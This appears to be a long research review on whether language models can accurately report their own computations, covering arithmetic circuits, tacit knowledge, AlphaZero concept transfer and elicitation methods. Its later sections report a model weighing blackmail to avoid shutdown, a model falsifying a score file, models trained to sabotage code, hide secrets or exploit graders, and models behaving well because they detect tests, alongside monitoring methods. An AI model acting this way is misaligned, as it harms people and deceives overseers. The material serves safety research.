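A good reconstruction is also weak evidence that a description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text scores well if it picks out the right activation, regardless of what it says about the activation's role. They imagine a description that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of "sorry". If so, the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without lowering the score.

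The same could happen with addition. If a description read "the sum ends in 5, so the model is carrying the 1", the first half might identify the activation well enough for a good reconstruction, and training would not penalize the mistaken second half. Replacing the representation of Texas with that of California in Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, tested what the representation does.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the experiment with the rabbit and the mouse does not answer this objection, even though editing the description changed the model's behaviour. They attribute the evidence to the intervention rather than the reconstruction score. The edited word led the reconstructor to a different activation, and the experimenters had to add the difference to the model to find out what that difference does.

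Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the gap between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. Denamganaï used the reconstructor to turn pairs of descriptions into activations and checked which activation was closer to the real one. The verbalizer's description produced a closer match than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It produced a closer match than the same description with one claim made false only 60.2 per cent of the time, with a margin of error that includes the 50 per cent expected by chance.

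That comparison used only 35 cases and one autoencoder. It also assumed that the verbalizer's original descriptions were true. Verbalizers often get details wrong, and such errors would make the two versions harder to tell apart. Still, the false claims were about the conversation, which should be the easiest kind to detect. Denamganaï did not test claims about how the model processes information.

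### Reports of arithmetic circuits

Nobody appears to have trained a model to report an arithmetic circuit. The best-understood circuits are in networks that produce no language, while those in language models are only partly known. Dalton notes that earlier work on language models had not found any representation that could be altered to change one digit of a sum correctly, update the carry and leave the rest of the calculation intact. Without such a representation, researchers have no complete description of ordinary addition in these models to use as a training label.

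In Dalton's own experiments, training on correct answers made the model's written procedure more useful, with no sign that the procedure described what happens in the activations any better. Probes found carries about equally well in the earliest and last versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. But when Dalton gave each version's written working to the others, the last version's working led to more correct answers in all of them.

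Researchers could adapt Plunkett and colleagues' design to train and test a model's reports about its own arithmetic. Their models could not guess the weights, which were random. The key frequencies of modular addition networks would also be hard to guess, since they vary between training runs and a model could not learn them from published papers. Researchers could train a language model on addition for many moduli and, if it developed a separate set of frequencies for each, confirm those frequencies by ablation. They could then train the model to report the frequencies for half of the moduli and test it on the other half.

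If the model succeeded, it would be reporting a detail of its own algorithm that it could not have read anywhere. Its account of how it combines the waves would be less convincing, because those steps would be much the same for every modulus. The model could learn to recite them from the training examples or a published paper without drawing on its own computation.

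## What kind of knowledge is recovered, and who has it

The work on modular addition found that a network adds by turning numbers into angles. It is debatable both that the researchers' knowledge of this is propositional and that the network has only know-how. A network with a well-understood circuit may have something more specific than an ability, and a researcher who can state an algorithm hasn't necessarily gained the skill it explains.

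### Tacit knowledge of addition

Budding takes from Davies the idea that a system can be related to a rule in a stronger or a weaker way. An old-fashioned expert system has explicit knowledge. It keeps "Paris is the capital of France" in a database and retrieves it when someone asks. At the other extreme is mere conformity to a rule. Tacit knowledge lies between the two, and Davies sets three conditions for it:

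- **Semantic description:** the system's inputs and outputs can be described as standing for something.
- **Causal systematicity:** when several input-output pairs share a pattern, one mechanism inside the system produces all of them.
- **Syntactic structure:** the inputs that belong to the pattern share a physical property, which engages that mechanism.

The most important condition is causal systematicity. Budding imagines a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". If the network is causally systematic, one mechanism handles every sentence about the Eiffel Tower. If it has memorised its training sentences, each sentence has its own route to "Paris". Both networks give the same answers, but researchers can distinguish them by intervening. Altering the shared mechanism changes the answer to every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, while altering a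 memorised route changes only one.

Davies thought typical neural networks could not meet the third condition. Their activity for a word varies with context, so "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" may share no pattern that stands for coffee. Budding replies that similar inputs only need to be close together in activation space for the same mechanism to process them.

As evidence of causal systematicity, Budding cites an experiment by Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, one of the models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark later found the helix. Meng and colleagues edited the weights of one MLP layer so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly didn't affect unrelated facts. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, partly because another group found that editing other layers worked about as well. So an edit may work in a layer where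 the model doesn't store the fact.

Neither Davies nor Budding discusses networks that add, but the conditions are easy to apply to them. The modular addition network uses the same few key frequencies for all 12,769 input pairs. The recovered formula implies that turning the sum by one step on every circle would raise every answer by 1, whereas changing an entry in a lookup table would change only one answer.

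During training, the network's excluded loss rose while its answers to the training pairs stayed the same. In Davies's terms, the rise tracked how far the network had become causally systematic.

The network also meets the strict version of the third condition, because each number has a single row in the embedding table, whichever number it is paired with. Meeting the first condition shows less than it seems to. If you multiplied every label by 3, modulo 113, the network's answers would still be correct, because 3a + 3b = 3(a + b). Nothing inside the network determines whether a given token stands for 5 or for 15. Davies requires only that such a description be possible, so the network meets the first condition, but the researchers decide which number each token stands for.

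Causal systematicity is always relative to a pattern. Among the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, the neurons for results between 150 and 180 are a shared mechanism for those problems but not for addition in general. If the model had only such heuristics, it would have tacit knowledge of many narrow regularities and would merely conform, most of the time, to the rule of addition. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B suggest a broader mechanism, since sums of many sizes depended on them. How much a model tacitly knows about addition therefore depends on how many sums share a mechanism, which experiments can measure.

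Some networks may only partly embody a theory of what they can do. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) contrasts two ways of relating a network to such a theory. On the standard view, the theory describes an idealised part of the network's behaviour, but tacit knowledge of the theory doesn't explain that behaviour. In what the paper calls a rogue model, one of two systems, or one aspect of a single system, embodies the theory. A network halfway through grokking seems to fit the rogue model, since it has a wave circuit alongside its memorised answers.

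Budding also discusses the philosopher W. V. Quine's objection to tacit knowledge of grammar. Many sets of rules fit what a speaker says, and if the speaker states none of them, it is unclear what makes one set the right one. Davies's conditions offer an answer, because interventions can show which causal structure is there. Interventions can rule out a lookup table, but the objection still applies at a finer level of detail. Méloux and colleagues found that many incompatible explanations of one network can pass the same tests.

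Less specific claims about a network's tacit knowledge are therefore safer. Whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, it uses the same few frequencies for every pair of inputs, so it has tacit knowledge of addition modulo 113. Claiming that it has tacit knowledge of the formula for the cosine of a sum is riskier.

A similar test applies to the parts of a circuit. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes that an internal state represents something if four conditions hold: it carries information about that thing, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour, and the state helps cause that behaviour. The key frequencies appear to meet all four. The sixth frequency in the embedding, 31, also carries information about the numbers, but the neurons don't use it, so it fails at least the last condition. None of the conditions requires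 the system to be able to report the state, and Yetman's standard examples of representations, such as an animal's internal map, are unconscious.

### Whether the network knows how to add

Gilbert Ryle, who made the distinction between knowing how and knowing that famous, argued in 1949 that know-how does not consist in knowing truths. Considering a truth is something a person can do well or badly. If doing anything well required first considering a truth, then considering that truth well would require first considering another, and nobody could ever begin. On this view, called anti-intellectualism, adding well does not require consulting the formula, which describes the performance from outside.

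Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the opposite view, intellectualism, in 2001. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intellectualists hold that a person knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for her to swim. An obvious objection is that you could watch a swimmer, learn from an instructor that you could swim in that way, and still not know how to swim. Intellectualists answer that you would know the right proposition, but not under the practical mode of presentation that know-how requires, which watching doesn't provide.

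Many critics find this idea obscure. Carlotta Pavese tries to clarify it by comparing practical modes of presentation to computer programs. A system represents a task practically when it breaks the task into steps it can already carry out. The modular addition network does something like this, since it reduces addition to multiplications and sums that its layers can perform. On this reading, the network and the researcher might grasp the same way of adding, the network practically and the researcher as an observer. Their knowledge would still differ in content, because the researcher knows a fact about the network.

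Supporters of either view may still deny that the network knows how to add. Intellectualists normally require belief, and philosophers on both sides connect know-how with what someone can do intentionally. The encyclopedia gives the example of Susie, who smokes to annoy Joe and taps on her cigarette pack without noticing. Joe doesn't mind the smoke but can't stand the tapping. Susie annoys him every time, but she doesn't know how to annoy him. It is hard to see how a network whose only outputs are scores for 113 numbers could intend anything, so "only knows how to add" may credit it with too much. Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge don't include belief or intention. Budding leaves open whether a state that meets them counts as knowledge in any stronger sense.

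Intellectualists hold that know-how is knowledge of a proposition, and that someone can have it without being able to state the proposition. Skilled people often can't, but intellectualists argue that treating this as an objection confuses knowing how to do something with knowing how to explain it. Stanley's example is a punch-drunk boxer who can't put his way of fighting a left-hander into general terms. On Stanley's view, the boxer still has propositional knowledge, even though he can only act it out and say, "This is the way I fight against a southpaw."

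People can also have a skill and a false belief about how they do it. Ball players who run to make a catch shift their gaze ahead of the ball, but believe they watch it the whole time. Intellectualists can answer that the players also have a true belief about how to catch, which shows in what they do. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 can be read in the same two ways. An intellectualist might say the model has a false belief that it can state and a true one that it can only act on. A follower of Ryle might say it has an ability and a false belief. Someone who doubts that models have beliefs could restate either version without mentioning beliefs.

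No experiment on the circuit would favour one reading over the other, because both are consistent with the same circuit and the same false explanation. Brandt (2025) argues in *Ryle vs. intellectualism* that even the contrast between Ryle's view and Stanley and Williamson's is less clear than philosophers commonly assume.

### People who misdescribe their own thinking

Speakers who can't state the rules of their grammar resemble the small network, which produces no explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku is more like a person who gives a confident but mistaken explanation. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed psychological experiments and concluded that people who explain their own judgments may be applying a general theory of what would plausibly cause such a judgment, rather than remembering how they made it. Their explanation is correct when the theory happens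 to match the actual cause.

In one experiment they reviewed, people received painful electric shocks during a learning task and then agreed to repeat it. Some heard a good reason to repeat it, such as the importance of the research, and others heard a poor one. Those who heard a poor reason learned better the second time and had a weaker skin response, as if they had decided the shocks weren't so bad. But they did not report significantly less pain. In another experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions, and some of them changed their minds. When the experimenters asked these people what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had already held their new opinion then.

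If Nisbett and Wilson are right, an outsider with the same general theories should often give the same explanation as the person concerned. Blandfort found something similar in language models, whose predictions about themselves were no better than their predictions about AI agents in general. An explanation based on general theories could be correct without being grounded in the process it describes. Other psychologists have objected that people have access to some of their own mental processes, so Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion may hold only under certain conditions.

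The comparison with Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks down when people are asked how they remembered something. Someone asked how they came up with their mother's maiden name will usually say that it just came to them. Nisbett and Wilson note that people are often stumped by questions about memory and perception, but answer fluently when asked why they like someone or why they behaved as they did. Haiku's method relies on features that work like entries in a memorised addition table, so "it just came to me" would have been closer to the truth. Yet the model gave a fluent explanation, perhaps because people who explain sums in writing nearly always show their working.

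The evidence also differs, because the experimenters compared groups of people and inferred what must have affected them, while Lindsey and colleagues could compare Haiku's explanation with the calculation behind a single answer.

### Learning from AlphaZero

Knowing the wave algorithm does not make a researcher better at arithmetic. Anyone who has worked through the example with P = 7 can add by rotation, but more slowly than by ordinary addition. Tasks that a network does better than people make it easier to test whether knowledge recovered from the network can give people a new skill.

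Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried this with chess. AlphaZero is a program from DeepMind that taught itself to play at a superhuman level without studying human games. It chooses a move by exploring possible continuations with the help of a neural network. The researchers assumed that a chess concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations, and looked for directions that separate the continuation AlphaZero preferred from worse ones:

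make |v₁| + |v₂| + … as small as possible, such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at each step

Here z⁺ denotes the network's activations in the preferred continuation, and z⁻ denotes its activations in a worse one. Keeping the sum of absolute values small favours directions that involve few neurons.

This produced far too many candidate concepts, so the researchers kept only those that seemed teachable and new. To test teachability, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. To test novelty, they compared how well activations from AlphaZero's own games and from human games described the remaining concepts. They removed 27.1 per cent of these because the activations from AlphaZero's games were not consistently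 better.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved puzzles illustrating the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

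| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. With four players, the study is only a proof of concept, as Schut and colleagues say. The puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared the concept puzzles with randomly chosen positions, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters.

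One puzzle shows why the concepts are hard to name. The grandmaster placed a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king just enough to make a queen sacrifice work. Several moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose without the pawn move.

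Players already knew how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a piece, but the combination was new. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept and warn that their description may not capture its full depth. They also admit that it is not obvious what this puzzle has in common with others for the same concept.

Nanda and colleagues can state what their modular addition network does, but the statement gives nobody a new ability. The chess study had almost the opposite result, since the grandmasters seem to have gained an ability that nobody can fully state. The chess researchers do have an exact description of each concept, the direction v, and can use it to find further examples, but v is a list of numbers, and a chess player can't learn from it what to look for.

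Human concepts may describe only part of what such networks compute. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but in deeper layers accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may hold familiar ones in a form the analysis missed, as happened with multiplication before Nguyen ordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms.

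### What a statement adds

If stating an algorithm doesn't convey a skill, it must be useful for something else. One answer comes from work on understanding, which many philosophers distinguish from knowing a collection of facts. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and describe three levels of it in language models:

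- **Conceptual understanding:** the model connects different appearances of one thing. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, for example.
- **State-of-the-world understanding:** the model connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player.
- **Principled understanding:** the model stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them.

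By this standard, the modular addition network seems to reach the highest level within its tiny domain, because it replaced thousands of memorised answers with one circuit. Beckmann and Queloz add that language models use such circuits alongside cruder heuristics. A model may therefore use both on a single sum, and could have principled understanding of only part of a task.

But the philosophical accounts they build on also connect understanding with handling new circumstances and working out what would happen if things were different. Here the researcher can do much more than the network. The network can add pairs it has never seen, but only modulo 113. A researcher can add modulo 127 by changing P in the formula, whereas the network has no tokens for the extra numbers and would need new training.

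A researcher can also predict the effect of deleting frequency 14, and can look for the same waves in a network that multiplies or draws letters, as Nguyen and Kim and colleagues did. Other people can check the statement and apply it to other cases, which they can't do with a skill that exists only inside one network.

### Whether valuable abilities can be written down

Recovered algorithms can be written as rules, but they may be the exception among the things a language model knows. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that we know more than we can tell, and Cheng (2026) applies this idea to language models in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. If a set of readable rules could fully describe what a language model does, it would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists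 and writing down their rules. Expert systems are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists, and that whatever makes language models better can't be written as rules.

The history shows only that the expert systems people built were weaker. Their rules came from what specialists could say when asked. If Polanyi is right, that method was bound to miss much of what the specialists knew. Nanda and colleagues recovered their algorithm without asking the network anything, so the failure of interviews is weak evidence about what such work can find. A complete set of rules for a language model would be an expert system as capable as the model, and the argument assumes that no such system can exist.

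Cheng also argues, more fundamentally, that language, logic and even mathematical formulas are made of separate symbols, so they can never fully capture a skill that depends on many factors continuously affecting one another. In the ancient Chinese story of Cook Ding, a master butcher, the best angle for the knife depends on such factors, including the gap between the bones and the force of the last cut.

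The modular addition network is a counterexample to the general form of this claim. It works with continuous quantities, and the effect of one input depends on the other, yet a short formula accounts for nearly all the variation in its logits. The network's skill doesn't seem to depend on what the formula leaves out, since it performed no worse when the researchers removed everything outside the key frequencies.

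Cheng extends the argument to models that explain themselves, citing Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem concerns what certain formal systems can prove about arithmetic. It doesn't prevent a system from describing itself, since programmers have long written programs that print their own complete source code. A model also wouldn't need a complete description of itself to report how it added 36 and 59.

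A weaker version of Cheng's claim is harder to dismiss. The best recovered algorithms are for tasks like addition, which are easy to program without a neural network, so they don't show that anyone could write down how a model judges an argument or tells a good joke. A full description might exist but be too long for anyone to read, which for most purposes would be as bad as having none. Cheng accepts that partial findings about features and circuits are valuable, and objects only to the hope of a complete explanation.

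AlphaZero's concepts lie in between. They go beyond what the best players knew, and the researchers could describe them only roughly in words, which supports Cheng. The grandmasters also learned them much as Cook Ding's apprentices might have done, by studying examples of a master's work. But the researchers had to find the concepts inside the network before they could choose which examples to show.

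## What this means for methods that ask the model

Elicitation is the general term for getting a model to reveal what it knows or can do, and the simplest method is to ask. The false account of 36 + 59 suggests an argument about the limits of asking:

1. A model's answer is evidence about its procedure only if information about the procedure can influence the words of the answer.
2. For some procedures, no such information reaches the words.
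3. Rewarding honesty encourages a model to give the most accurate answer it can with the information that does reach the words.
4. Rewarding honesty therefore can't bring out those procedures by itself.

### How well the evidence supports each step

The first step follows from the definition of a grounded report. An ungrounded report can still be true, but it adds no evidence of its own.

The second step is the weakest. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 shows only that the model did not give an accurate account on one occasion. The J-space experiments suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5 computes 4 + 17 outside the part of its activations that it can report from. But in the same study, the length of a line entered the J-space as soon as a question called for it, so a quantity missing from the J-space during a task may still be able to enter it.

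The design of transformers creates some barriers to self-report. Attention in layer 20 reads what earlier positions held on entering layer 20. If a result first appears after layer 45, the first 45 layers can't use it when the model processes later words, unless the model has written it in its output. This fits Atkinson and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-14B reported its preferences much better when it had to store them in early layers.

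It is hard to show that a particular cause never appears in a model's explanation. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, began multiple-choice questions with a statement that an expert had picked a certain wrong option. In three models, this raised the share of answers choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their choice, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent.

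The models might have explained their answers without using the expert's opinion at all, or they might have used it without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models to find out which. In one model, a direction in the activations almost perfectly identified the option that the expert had named. Changing the activations along it affected the explanation more than a comparable random direction did, which many researchers would take as proof that the explanation used the cue. Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction in the same way, but with the labels scrambled so that it carried no information about the expert's choice. It reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. The quantity that matters is therefore

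specificity = effect of the real direction − effect of the matched control

None of the three main models passed this kind of test. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control edits differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that access to the cue is "not established", which is weaker than saying that the models lack it. For causes like this one, the second step is still unresolved.

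The third step depends on who gives the reward. A grader who reads a correct sum followed by an account of carrying has no reason to object, and might even mark down an account of two parallel estimates. A grader who knew about the circuit could at least teach the model to say, truthfully, that it doesn't know how it adds, but that wouldn't reveal the method. Training on correct reports can achieve more, as it did with GPT-4o's decision weights, but the researchers first had to measure those weights another way.

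Models are also especially likely to give a false account of how they add, because they can do small sums without writing anything down and their training text is full of explanations that describe a different method. Explanations of choices can be more informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict a model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is compatible with Eftekharizadeh's result, because an explanation can help predict many choices and still leave out the cause of a particular one. Small models may also be worse at explaining themselves. The gains rose steadily with size among Qwen 3 models, including a 1.7-billion-parameter model that Eftekharizadeh also studied, but showed no clear trend among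 proprietary models.

### Translating or imitating

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center, describes a related problem using an imagined AI that protects a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions. In some forecasts, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. The predictor has to represent the tampering in some way to forecast the video correctly, but people who watch the video see nothing wrong.

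The proposed remedy is a reporter, an added part of the model that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply training answers only for situations they understand, and two very different reporters would answer correctly in all of those situations.

The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is in the vault or in the thief's bag. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that. The two differ only when a person would be fooled, which is when the answer matters. They give the same answers in training, so they have the same loss, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce. Any mistake in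 the human answers would favour the simulator, because the simulator would reproduce it.

One later proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a translator has access to more detail than the video shows. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A simulator could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the video, so its answers would vary without being any truer. A model rewarded for varied accounts of its sums could likewise switch at random between two textbook methods.

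The account of carrying the 1 resembles the human simulator's answers. A person who saw only the question and the answer 95 would expect this explanation, and ordinary human graders would accept it. But Claude 3.5 Haiku could have produced it without simulating a person, just by copying the explanations in its training text.

The analogy also fails in a more important way, because Christiano and colleagues want answers to easily understood questions about the outside world. The location of a diamond is a value that the predictor may hold in its activations. A procedure is how the predictor combines such values, and the predictor need not hold any value that represents the procedure itself. A perfect direct translator could truthfully report that the diamond is gone without being able to say how the predictor worked this out. Solving the problem of latent knowledge would therefore not automatically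 enable a model to describe its own arithmetic accurately.

### Knowledge that a model withholds

Some models can state what they know but have learned not to. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a secret and deny knowing it. One gave hints about a secret word without saying it. Another followed encoded instructions but would not reveal them. The third answered questions as if it knew whether the user was a man or a woman, but denied knowing when asked.

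A smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. In the harder test, the prompts asked for the secret directly. In one of the most successful methods, the researchers began the model's reply with something like "My secret is:" and let it continue. In another, they had the model write the user's next message, on the theory that it had learned to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant. Internal methods gave the auditor information from the model's activations, such as the words that the logit lens showed in a middle layer.

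| Secret | Starting the reply or writing as the user | Internal methods |
|---|---|---|
| User's gender | Over 90% success | Better than reading the reply alone, but less successful |
| Encoded instruction | Over 90% success | Better than reading the reply alone, but less successful |
| Secret word | Mostly failed | Mostly failed |

The secret word was harder to recover because training had strongly suppressed that English word. The researchers succeeded more often when they also asked for the word in another language. Neither adding random noise to the activations nor showing the model many examples of an assistant giving away secrets helped much by itself.

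Starting the reply worked because these models had an accurate answer available, and training had only blocked the usual way of giving it. There is no reason to expect the same method to work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. If its reply began "The method I really used was", it would presumably continue with another textbook method, though nobody has reported trying this.

The internal methods may find nothing when a model refuses to reveal a secret, because it can refuse without using the secret. On ordinary prompts, where the model had to use its secret to answer, information from the activations helped the auditor in most settings. Researchers who want to learn how a model adds should likewise examine its activations while it is adding, because its activations while it explains may contain nothing about the method.

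### Matching the method to the question

Asking about a fact, an intention, a decision factor and an algorithm are different tasks, and no single method suits all of them.

| Method | Most useful for | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | Facts the model can state, and ideas about what influenced a decision | Very low | An answer that doesn't draw on the state in question |
| Reading the chain of thought | Intentions and steps in long tasks | Low, if the developer makes it available | Anything the model works out without writing it down |
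| Behavioural tests | Decision factors | Moderate, since each factor needs its own test | Factors nobody thought to vary, and models that act differently in tests |
| Reading activations | Unspoken facts and intentions | Access to the model's internals, and extra training for some tools | Content the tool can't express, and how the model combines what the tool shows |
| Full reverse-engineering | Algorithms | Very high | Other mechanisms, and behaviour on inputs outside the study |

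Asking a model what facts it knows is a sensible start, but a denial is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" dangerous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model might fail every question about the facts and still contain them.

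The most direct way to identify a decision factor is a paired test like Eftekharizadeh's, which runs each question with and without the suspected influence. It needs no access to activations, but someone has to suspect the influence first. Asking the model can suggest candidates, and Li and colleagues showed that training can make a model much better at predicting the results of such a test.

Methods that take less work each provide only part of the evidence needed to identify an algorithm. For example, patterns in a model's errors can rule out some algorithms. So far, researchers have identified algorithms convincingly only by combining activation measurements with interventions.

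### Looking for intentions

Intentions are the most important case for safety and the hardest to check by asking, since a model with a harmful plan has a reason to deny it. Reading the chain of thought can help if the plan is so complicated that the model has to write it out. But Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

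Anthropic has used the Jacobian lens to look for intentions that models leave unstated. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. Anthropic reports that "leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in the J-space as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. "Fake" and "fictional" had appeared early on, before the model wrote anything. Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in the unmodified test, but it sometimes did when the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional".

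This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested, which a purely behavioural test could not have shown. A word in the lens also does not prove that the model intends to act on it. "Blackmail" was in the J-space of a model that did not blackmail anyone, and the word may have reflected only the model's understanding of the emails.

In another case, from an audit before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. A careful check of the file would have caught the edit, but the lens added evidence that the model represented it as manipulation and was not making an innocent mistake.

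*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also examines models trained to misbehave. One tended to write subtly sabotaged code. Even on ordinary requests, when its code looked unremarkable, its J-space contained words such as "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of the reply. The J-space of an unmodified model contained nothing similar. A second model was trained to exploit biases in the systems that grade models during training, and its J-space contained the words "reward" and "bias".

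These are the clearest successes, because the comparison with the unmodified model shows that the words came from the training. But narrow training may leave traces that are unusually easy to read. In an earlier version of their study, Cywiński and colleagues found that their internal methods worked unrealistically well on the secret word until they mixed a large amount of unrelated conversation into the training data. A harmful goal that developed gradually in ordinary training might be harder to detect.

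Activation verbalizers have had similar uses. In the audit of Opus 4.6, those trained by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with access to a verbalizer were better than others at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. The tools are also improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version of the Jacobian lens that sorts activations into clusters, estimates a separate Jacobian for each and gives little weight to the noisy ones. In their preliminary tests, it showed the unspoken steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. It still produces a list of words, so a person has to decide what a word such as "realistic" means in context.

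### Whether an overseer needs the algorithm

Someone responsible for a model's safety could reply that all that matters is what the model will do. If its answers are right and its mistakes are predictable, the method behind them may be of only scientific interest.

Sometimes, however, the algorithm predicts mistakes that a textbook account does not. Compare these two sums:

123 + 392 + 136 = 651

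192 + 181 + 225 = 598

In the school method, both sums carry a 1 into the hundreds column, and there is no reason to expect an error in one carry more than in the other. According to Wen and colleagues, Qwen3-4B gets the carry by rounding down a noisy estimate. The exact value is 1.51 in the first sum and 1.98 in the second. With noise of about 0.05, the first estimate will almost never cross a whole number, but the second will often reach 2, which would turn 598 into 698. The model may well get sums this short right, but in the ten-digit sums that Wen and colleagues tested, errors were most common in columns like the hundreds column of the second sum.

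In another example, GPT-J gives some answers that are too low by exactly 10, and the wave with period 10 explains these errors better than forgotten carries do.

Nobody asked either model how it adds, so these cases compare the recovered mechanisms with the textbook account that a model would probably give. Knowing a mechanism also doesn't guarantee good predictions. Nikankin and colleagues expected Llama 3 8B to fail on problems that few of its rules covered, but it didn't. Bie and colleagues studied only the answers of much larger models and found that close carries cause errors.

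For arithmetic, then, the objection is largely right. An overseer who wants to know how often a model adds incorrectly should give it a lot of sums. This works because anyone can check a sum, and because a model has no obvious reason to add differently in a test. Neither condition holds for the diamond in the vault, where the video can look fine even when the diamond is gone. The second condition also failed when Sonnet 4.5 recognised the blackmail scenario as staged. In such cases overseers need evidence from inside the model, though often a single fact, such as whether the video shows what is really in the vault, would be enough.

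### The problem of scale

Full reverse-engineering has not kept up with the size of language models. Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of prompts. Each graph also covers just one prompt, and a model with millions of users receives far more prompts than anyone could study this way.

Researchers have changed their priorities accordingly. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Its main project had been breaking models down into understandable components and explaining how these work together. Lindsey says the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately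 or within 6 to 18 months.

A complete account of a model has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has been more practical. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. There are also urgent reasons to use them. If models write down less of their reasoning, monitors will have to look inside them. Claude and other AI systems have also been involved in incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems. Investigations of these incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and investigators can learn that without a complete account of the model.

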